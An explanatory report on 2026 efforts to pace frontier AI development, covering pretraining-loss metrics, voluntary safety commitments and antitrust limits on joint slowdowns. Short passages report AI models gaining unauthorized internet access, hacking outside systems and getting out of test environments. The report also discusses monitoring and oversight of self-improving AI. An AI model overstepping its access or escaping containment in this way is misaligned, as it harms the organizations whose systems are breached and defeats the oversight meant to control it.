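METR's access also allowed it to correct the impression Anthropic had given. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR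 calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference mattered because Anthropic's own safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold.

METR's estimate shows how much there was to slow down, but it would be unfair to conclude from it that Anthropic ignored its own call. Much of the acceleration happened before Amodei published his essay, and METR finished the estimate only about six weeks afterwards.

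### OpenAI's pauses and the models that followed

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face and before Amodei asked anyone to slow down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes another pause, from September 20 to October 1. A research model had gained limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it dealt with the problem. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access.

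OpenAI did not make either pause conditional on what its rivals did. Both were short responses to its own security failures, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for months over a danger that had not yet materialized. They are better evidence of how much a company loses by pausing first. In the two-firm example, a firm that holds back alone gets nothing. But by late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and was still among the leading developers. A company evidently does not lose its place at the frontier by pausing for about two weeks, even if its rivals carry on.

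Anthropic does seem to have carried on developing models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes charts Anthropic published in December that include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's strongest released model.

Keeping a model private does little to slow recursive self-improvement, because a company can still use it to build the next one. It can also make the race harder for others to see. Anthropic could still argue that it was being careful by keeping these models inside the company, and some of its employees thought it should keep them there. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) cites a late November Axios report that many staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models were safe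 to release. They were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and even whether to train them.

Amodei did not promise to stop either. In his September essay, he wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe, and having outsiders confirm this, rather than halting training. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

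The same essay outlines legislation based on five principles:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to submit to testing and auditing.
- They would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Further rules would govern the pace of the frontier as a whole.

Amodei says Anthropic has taken its first voluntary steps towards following this framework and hopes to formalize them over time. The first three principles mainly require a company to reveal what it is doing, and Anthropic can adopt them alone without giving up much. The last two would require it to give up speed. By December 2026, outsiders could see more of what the companies were doing, which was the clearest change since the September essay. There was little sign that the companies were building more slowly.

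### A common measure of progress

Limiting the speed of AI development requires a way to measure it. Five days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic published metrics for doing so (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the whole industry should use a single measure, how well each company's models predict text.

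During pretraining, a language model learns to predict a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a 50 percent chance, and 0 if it was certain of that token. Researchers average the loss over a long text that the model has not seen before, and call the result pretraining loss or log-perplexity.

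Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that the figures cover 13 models and come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing this would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), writing that laboratories rarely share such data and that he was "responding in kind". Neither company had made its disclosure conditional on the other's, but reciprocating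 as Anthropic did makes it worthwhile for a company to go first.

The new measure has the clear advantage of capturing gains from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on the computing power in a training run would miss, though such a limit would be simpler to state. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. A cap at that level would have let most of them through. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) made a similar point, that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such gains in efficiency.

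### Where the companies disagree

Pachocki wanted to use the measure to set "common limits". Developers would commit not to go beyond a certain level, based on perplexity and other measurements, until researchers reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki expects "transformative capabilities" to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. At the speed of 2026, a developer would pass through that range in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the earlier speed.

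Davidmanheim objects that the two companies' figures are not comparable, because Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word. For example, each company's model might have a total loss of 1,400 on the same text. If OpenAI splits the text into 2,000 tokens and Anthropic splits it into 2,800, their average losses are 0.70 and 0.50. Anthropic's model would then seem to be far past the limit, even though both models predict the text equally well. The companies could fix this by using the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of letters. An outside evaluator would probably have to keep the text, because neither company could safely give it to the other. A model trained on it would get an unrealistically low loss.

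Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version of the limit, under which nobody would train a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. They list four problems that Pachocki himself had raised:

- Companies' results are hard to compare.
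- A loss figure does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability.
- It misses improvements made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low it can go.

Larsen and colleagues add that a company could game a perplexity limit by keeping its models' measured loss above the limit while the models became more powerful. An extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, for example, would predict ordinary text worse than it otherwise could. They still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because perplexity is at least a number.

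Kaplan also sees three drawbacks to using loss as the basis for a limit, though he calls it an excellent research tool. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two companies with the same loss could therefore have models of very different ability. He published Anthropic's scores on a broader index of capabilities alongside the loss curve.

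The companies also want a limit for somewhat different purposes. Pachocki wants developers to wait until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan judges the measure by whether it would help prevent recursive self-improvement from happening without human oversight. On December 8, AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reported that the two companies disagreed on both the unit of measurement and the threshold for slowing down. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reported the same.

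A limit on how far models may go affects competitors differently from a limit on how fast they improve. Suppose everyone agrees to stop at 0.70, on a measure where lower is better, and all developers are improving by 0.156 a year. A leader at 0.71 has to stop in about three weeks, while a rival at 0.76 can continue for twenty weeks. By then the leader has lost its whole advantage, and both start again from the same place when researchers reach the milestone. The leader therefore has a strong reason to resist such a limit or dispute the measure. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such a close race is also the most dangerous kind. A speed limit of the sort Amodei wants would leave the leader ahead, so it should be easier for the leader to accept and harder for everyone else.

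## Joint promises brokered by governments, 2023 to 2026

On September 12, 2026, leaders of four rival AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development but made no promises to one another. On September 29, their companies signed a joint set of safety promises at the White House, together with Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. Governments had twice before persuaded rival developers to make joint promises, in Washington in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Of the three sets, only the Seoul one includes a promise to stop developing a model that is too dangerous.

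### What a government adds

An executive who proposes joint restraint to his rivals reveals that he wants to slow down, and they may use that against him. Accepting a president's invitation reveals much less. A government can also have every company sign the same text on the same day, so that none has to go first.

Government involvement also makes promises more public. A company that breaks a promise made beside a president may have to explain itself to customers, reporters and Congress, rather than just disappointing a few competitors. The American public was already worried about AI in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a poll in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development.

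Governments can also set deadlines. If a company promises to hire an auditor by December 31 and hasn't done so by then, it has clearly broken its promise, whereas without a deadline it could keep claiming to be looking for one.

Finally, a government can threaten to pass a law. Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping a promise costs a company 1 and a strict law would cost it 5. If a breach would raise the chance of such a law from 10 to 40 percent, the expected cost of the breach is 1.5, and the company does better to keep its promise. If Congress is so inattentive that the chance rises only to 20 percent, the expected cost is 0.5, and the company does better to break it. The threat does not deter a company that wants the law anyway. Amodei has called for binding rules, so Anthropic needs some other reason to keep its promises.

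### The three texts compared

| | White House commitments, July 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | Seven American companies, then eight more in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024 | 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, then four more | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia |
| **Deadline** | None, though the companies agreed to start immediately | A published safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025 | None at first, then dates in December 2026 and January 2027 |
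| **Who checks** | Nobody | Nobody | An outside auditor or evaluator that the company hires |
| **Stated penalty for a breach** | None | None | None |

President Biden's administration brokered the first set of promises with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The British and South Korean governments hosted the Seoul summit, where Zhipu AI of China was among the signatories. Two more Chinese companies joined later. No Chinese company signed either White House text.

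The next table compares the main clauses. The 2023 column follows the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and the 2026 column follows the long extracts in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Internal and external security tests before release | The same, with risk assessments during training where appropriate | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment during training and deployment |
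| **A level of danger at which to stop** | None | Each company sets its own | None |
| **Protection of model weights** | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| **Public reporting** | Each system's capabilities, limits and appropriate uses | The same, plus a safety framework | Not mentioned |
| **Oversight inside the company** | Not specified | Clear roles and enough resources | An internal team and an independent committee of the board |
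| **Contact between rivals** | Sharing information about risks | Working towards sharing information | Regular meetings on standards and best practices |

The Seoul signatories reaffirmed most of the 2023 list and added the thresholds. The Accord's signatories left out several earlier promises, including the one to protect model weights from theft. If a rival obtains a leader's stolen weights, the rival catches up at once, and the leader has less room to slow down.

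The 2023 promises also had a gap in scope, because at first they covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company that stayed behind the leaders could keep releasing models that the promises didn't cover. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House extended the promises to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

### How companies scored on the 2023 promises

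Wang, Huang and colleagues assessed all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a paper from a 2025 conference on AI ethics. They used the commitments' own wording to divide the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. A company got a point for an item only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count.

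OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The average was 54 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent, so the other ten companies must have averaged below 50 percent. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to score higher, and Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, scored zero, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50 percent.

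A zero in the study can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. This ambiguity matters most for security, because a detailed account of a company's defenses could help a thief. Some of the 11 companies develop few models of their own and had little to protect. But secrecy is only a partial excuse, because a company could confirm that it has an insider threat program without explaining how the program works.

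The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because a leading developer might have tested its models and published the results without promising the White House it would. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report, perhaps six months after signing, what they have done about each promise. They also recommend more precise wording and promises that fit each company's business.

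The study's score treats a company that says nothing about its promises the same as one that neglects them, so a company deciding whether to slow down cannot use the score to become confident that its rivals are holding back.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The main Seoul promise was easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework. The deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025. Ten months later, METR counted frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Two of those 12, Magic and Nvidia, had joined after Seoul, so at most 10 of the original 16 companies met the deadline. Mistral AI, which is based in Paris, still had no framework.

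Meta and Microsoft both published their frameworks in the week before the summit opened. They might have published them eventually anyway, but the timing suggests that neither wanted to arrive without one. The companies that missed the deadline faced no formal penalty.

The signatories had promised to explain what they would do if a model's risks reached their thresholds, and not to develop or deploy the model if they could not reduce those risks. Twelve signatories published frameworks, but only eight of them, or 40 percent of all signatories, included conditions for halting development.

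### The Accord's four layers

President Trump published the Accord on his social media platform after meeting the executives on September 29. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" in the Accord's name is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not a reference to AI that surpasses people.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. They agreed that each company would set up "four layers of controls and audits":

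- Internal controls to monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and to keep them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team to make sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

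The clause about hacking was a response to recent incidents. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments.

The Accord's board committee would make it harder for executives to suppress safety warnings, because the staff who run the controls would also report to directors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The directors would still need enough expertise to recognize a serious warning.

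### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Mascellino notes that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of repercussions for companies that don't comply. Companies also appear to be able to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

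A moral obligation can still influence a company that expects others to learn of a breach and disapprove. But if an auditor found that a company's controls had failed and the company kept the report to itself, neither the public nor the other signatories would know to object. The nuclear utilities also keep INPO's findings from the public, but every chief executive sees how the others' plants rank. The Accord's signatories could do something similar at their regular meetings, although they have not promised to.

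The government can also punish a company without relying on the Accord. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, possibly including one that falsely claimed to have passed an audit. The administration had also delayed new models earlier in 2026. A company might therefore keep its promises in order to stay on good terms with officials, though it could not tell in advance which breach would provoke them.

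In October, Trump chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to lead a task force on AI (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

### The deadlines of December 3

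The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force met the companies and they agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists these dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The White House named SpaceX, which owns xAI, as the sixth company.

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| **December 31, 2026** | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
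| **December 31, 2026** | Hire an outside auditor |
| **December 31, 2026** | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| **January 31, 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| **January 31, 2027** | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

The dates make the Accord more useful, because reporters can ask all six companies the same questions on the same day. But most of the tasks are preparatory. A company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The standards due in January are internal, so they could differ from company to company. Companies only have to "aim" to hold the board meeting on time.

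Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to audit a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both comply with audits of very different rigor. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or ask an auditor to examine only the controls it knows to be sound. Desai's firm sells audits of AI systems and would profit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the Accord does leave these matters undefined.

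A company that can choose among auditors has a good chance of finding a lenient one. If each of five auditors has an independent 30 percent chance of accepting a scope that leaves out the main danger, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one will. Desai recommends minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their commercial ties, independent review of their work, and reports that state what they did not examine. Such reports would be the easiest of these measures to adopt. They would make a narrow audit easy to spot, but only if the companies published them. Companies would also find it harder to steer embedded evaluators away from a problem than auditors who visit with a fixed list of questions.

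### Whether any of the promises limits speed

The Accord's reported wording does not limit how fast a company may develop AI. It contains no cap on training, no maximum rate of progress and no condition for a pause. Basu summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves.*" The companies promised to monitor their models and fix problems, but they could do both, and pass an audit of their controls, while training the next model as fast as possible.

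This omission is striking because the leaders of four of the six companies had endorsed a slower pace that same month. The most likely explanation is that Trump did not want a slowdown. A government that brings rivals together also influences what they discuss, and the executives could hardly expect him to sign a text that contradicted him days after he had rejected their concerns. The other two companies, Meta and Nvidia, had not endorsed a slower pace, and Nvidia sells the chips developers use to go faster.

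The 2023 promises did not limit speed directly, although testing a model before release can delay it. The Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks are too high comes closest to a limit, but it is weak because each company chooses its own threshold and judges whether a model has reached it. Even so, a developer that wanted its rivals to slow down in 2026 could appeal to the Seoul promise, which most of them had already signed. All the Accord's signatories are also bound by the Seoul text.

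The Accord could still help with a later slowdown. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models become more capable, and those standards could include a limit on speed. Companies would also find it easier to verify such a limit if auditors already had access to their systems. Both steps would require the companies to go beyond what they have promised.

### Preparing for a law or avoiding one

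Supporters of voluntary promises can argue that such promises make later laws easier to write and pass. Companies can try different methods before lawmakers choose one, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A company that already publishes a safety framework can't easily claim that publishing one is impossible, and it may want a law that makes its rivals do the same, as the DNA suppliers did. The best example is California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish the kind of framework that companies promised at Seoul.

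The promises also allow for later laws. The 2023 signatories intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect. The Accord's signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Zuckerberg called the Accord a start that the whole industry could accept, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), and Amodei called it only "a start".

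Critics reply that a promise can reduce the pressure to pass a law. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argues that the Accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In the DNA industry, talks about stricter private standards stalled once the government had proposed weaker ones. Politicians who can point to a signed agreement may likewise feel less need to pass anything stronger.

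The record in Washington supports the critics. When the Biden administration announced the 2023 promises, it also said it would issue an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation. It issued the order, which was binding, but Trump later rescinded it, and the voluntary promises outlasted it. Congress passed no general law on AI safety before Biden left office.

In 2026, the administration presented cooperation as an alternative to regulation. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. The companies also have political influence. The Straits Times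 reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The administration's stance and the donation make the threat of a law less credible, which gives the companies less reason to keep their promises, though neither proves that the companies signed to avoid a law.

Whether a promise leads to a law therefore seems to depend mostly on whether a legislature wants to act. California's lawmakers made a voluntary practice mandatory, but Congress did not. The evidence a promise produces also matters. Lawmakers would learn little from audits unless they were published, in which case they could see which controls fail most often and which companies have fallen behind. Amodei outlined legislation with speed limits less than two months after signing the Accord, so he did not treat it as a substitute for law. But a company that opposes such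 legislation can now tell Congress that it already has an auditor.

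## Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly about safety standards. If they used those meetings to agree to limit how fast they develop AI, they might violate antitrust law (called competition law in Europe), which forbids companies to agree to compete less. Courts distrust such agreements even when the companies say they serve the public, and a case about car pollution shows why.

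### The car makers' joint program on pollution

In the early 1950s, as scientists were tracing Los Angeles smog to car exhaust, the big American car makers set up a joint program to study the problem. They later agreed to share patents on pollution controls royalty-free. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had used this cooperation to avoid competing on pollution controls.

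One device captured gases that leaked inside the engine and returned them to be burned. The government alleged that the companies could have fitted it to cars across the country for the 1962 model year, and that some were willing to, but they agreed to wait until 1963. According to the complaint, they also agreed in 1964 to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. California then approved devices from other manufacturers, and the car makers fitted exhaust controls for the 1966 model year.

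The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting anything, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls. For ten years, it also restricted their exchange of confidential technical information and their joint statements to regulators about emissions.

If the allegations were true, the car makers had solved a coordination problem much like the one AI developers describe. Pollution controls made cars more expensive and mostly benefited people other than the buyer, so each company preferred that nobody install them. But if one company had gone ahead, regulators could have demanded the same of the rest. Agreeing on a date removed the worry that one would go first. Shared research and a clear date would also help AI companies keep to a slowdown, but the car makers' delay harmed the people who breathed the air. AI companies could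 likewise agree to put off an expensive safeguard, and outsiders would have trouble telling such an agreement from honest caution.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", so a court first asks whether the companies agreed to anything. A company that slows down by itself has made no agreement, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that customers who sue must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just that rivals behaved alike. OpenAI's training pauses in August and September 2026 therefore do not violate Section 1 if OpenAI decided on them alone.

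Companies can make an agreement without signing anything or even meeting. In the 1930s, the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors a letter, addressed to all eight, asking them to make competing cinemas charge more. There was no direct evidence that the distributors discussed it with one another, but each knew that the others had received the letter and that the plan made sense only if the others joined in. The distributors largely went along, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) that these facts were enough to infer a conspiracy.

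The letter worked by creating common knowledge, and a public call for a slowdown is useful for the same reason. This makes conditional commitments legally risky, because a company that makes one has in effect made its rivals an offer, and a rival that says yes may have accepted it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, can act against an offer to limit competition even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. On a public call with investors, Valassis had set out the terms on which it would stop competing with its only rival for customers.

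### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

If there was an agreement, the court next decides how to judge it. Some kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, which means the court will not consider the companies' reasons for making them. They include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts treat them this way because, in the Supreme Court's words, "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A joint pause looks like a limit on output, because the companies agree not to develop or release products.

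Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which usually works like this:

- The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, for example by making products worse or more expensive.
- The companies can reply that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible.
- The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved this with a less restrictive agreement.
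- If necessary, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

Courts judge a few limits on output under the rule of reason instead of condemning them automatically. Sports teams, for example, are competitors, but they must agree on rules to have games to sell. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts may also avoid automatic condemnation when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. No court has judged a pause that begins when an AI model fails a danger test, so AI companies could at least ask for the rule of reason.

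### Why the engineers' safety argument failed

Even under the rule of reason, AI companies might not be able to defend a pause by saying it protects the public. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbade members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead engineers to do cheap, dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

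The Court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, and that only Congress, not judges, could make exceptions for industries in which competition was thought to do harm. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether the danger was real.

This is a serious problem for AI developers. If they defended a slowdown in court by blaming the race between them, they would be making the engineers' argument that competition itself is dangerous.

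Companies can still cite safety in defense of an agreement if they can show that the safety benefit improves competition. A common safety test, for example, might help customers compare models. This argument does not work well for agreements meant to prevent a catastrophe, since most of the victims would not be customers. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient because the risks of frontier AI are so large and fall mostly on third parties. That is possible, but a company's lawyers could hardly count on it.

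### Asking the government together

Rivals have much more freedom when they ask the government to act. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had campaigned together for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to joint efforts to influence legislation, even if the companies hope to damage a competitor. In *Pennington* (1965), the Court confirmed that this protection also covers appeals to executive officials. AI companies can therefore jointly ask Congress for a binding limit on how fast they all develop AI, and their employees could safely ask the federal government for tools to control that pace.

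The protection does not cover a private deal the companies make while they wait for an answer, and it does not necessarily cover private standards bodies. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members, who voted down a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel makers had not been petitioning a government, even though many local governments routinely adopted the association's code. A court could rule the same way against a group of AI developers that wrote standards to keep out a rival.

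Encouragement from officials is not enough to protect companies from antitrust law either. Oil companies accused of propping up gasoline prices in the 1930s said that federal officials had known about their scheme and approved of it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that only approval given in the way Congress had specified would have protected them. The White House Accord was a voluntary pact, so the president's support for it probably would not protect companies that used its meetings to agree on a slowdown.

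### Four ways to cooperate

The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do.

| What the companies do | Likely treatment | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Share safety findings** | Rule of reason, and usually lawful | Including release dates, prices or product plans |
| **Adopt common tests** | Rule of reason, and usually lawful | Excluding rivals, or requiring everyone to stop when one model fails |
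| **Delay a release together** | Possibly illegal automatically | Having no specific flaw to fix and no end date |
| **Cap the rate of progress** | The most likely to be illegal automatically | Adding penalties for going faster |

Felstead thinks sharing incident reports and testing one another's models are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. The main legal risk is that rivals may also learn from an unreleased model's test results how good it is and when it will launch. If it is far behind their own models, they could then compete less hard. An independent evaluator can reduce this risk by passing on only the safety findings.

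Shared safety tests have some legal protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research and, since 2004, to organizations that write standards. Participants who notify the government and later lose a lawsuit pay actual damages rather than three times that amount. Felstead thinks jointly designed safety tests would probably qualify as research. But the law excludes agreements that restrict the sale or distribution of the participants' products, so it might not protect a promise to withhold any model that failed the tests.

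A joint delay is harder to defend. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that when one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and the others should all pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead goes through their four versions of this scheme:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
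- If the companies sign a contract to pause, they risk automatic illegality.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them all when to pause, they have a better argument for the rule of reason. But one company's failed test still stops another's work, so a court may look through the separate contracts.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

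A short delay would probably be easiest to defend if it were part of another useful project. Suppose three companies find the same security flaw in their models and agree to hold new releases for two weeks while they fix it together. They could argue that customers get better products and that the delay is no longer than the repair requires, a limit that a delay "until society is ready" does not have.

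A cap on the rate of progress would be the hardest to defend, because it would restrict the improvement that customers most want from competition. The car makers allegedly made a similar agreement that none would improve its cars before a set date. Whether AI companies expressed the cap in computing power, speed or how well their models predict text would make little difference.

The commitments, outside checks and consequences for cheating that would make a cap work also make it easier to attack in court because, as Felstead points out, they help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. Vague statements are safer in court, but they give rivals less reason to slow down.

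### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after the chief executives endorsed a slower pace on September 12, 2026, customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for northern California. Claims Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* says the plaintiffs are in Florida and California.

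They argue that a subscription is worth less if the companies agree to improve their models more slowly. As evidence of an agreement, they cite the executives' statements of September 12 and the employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Senior staff at several of the companies signed the letter, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

The plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, which they call a "shortcut." They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI "could kill us all" if self-serving agreements between companies control its safety.

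The executives' statements help the plaintiffs because they look like an offer from Amodei and acceptances from three rivals. But none of the statements set a speed, date or test, so the companies can argue that the executives agreed about a danger without agreeing on what to do. The July letter is weaker evidence because it asked the government for help, and the law protects such requests.

The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something. This may be difficult, because the companies appear to have kept racing after September. OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models that autumn, and METR found that Anthropic was improving its models faster than a year earlier.

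If the plaintiffs won, the damages could be large. Suppose 10 million people pay for these services and a court finds that the slowdown cost each of them $1 a month for a year. The total loss would be $120 million, which the law would triple to $360 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies. As of early December 2026, the press had reported no ruling in the case.

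### Whether the law is a real obstacle

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between companies "or at least enable" them. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that he wrote the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start giving the public confidence in its safety.

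These positions conflict less than they seem to. A company needs no antitrust exemption to admit evaluators, publish test results or pause its own training, and Altman could do all of that immediately. It may need one before it discusses a joint speed limit with its rivals. In the two-firm example, mutual restraint is worth 5 to each firm, and each must be at least two-thirds confident that the other will hold back. If the risk of a lawsuit lowers that 5 to 4.5, the required confidence rises to 80 percent. If it lowers the value below 4, each firm does better by racing while the other holds back, and the prisoner's dilemma returns.

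Felstead thinks the uncertainty does harm even if most safety cooperation is lawful. A company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal officials approve. But the Washington lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

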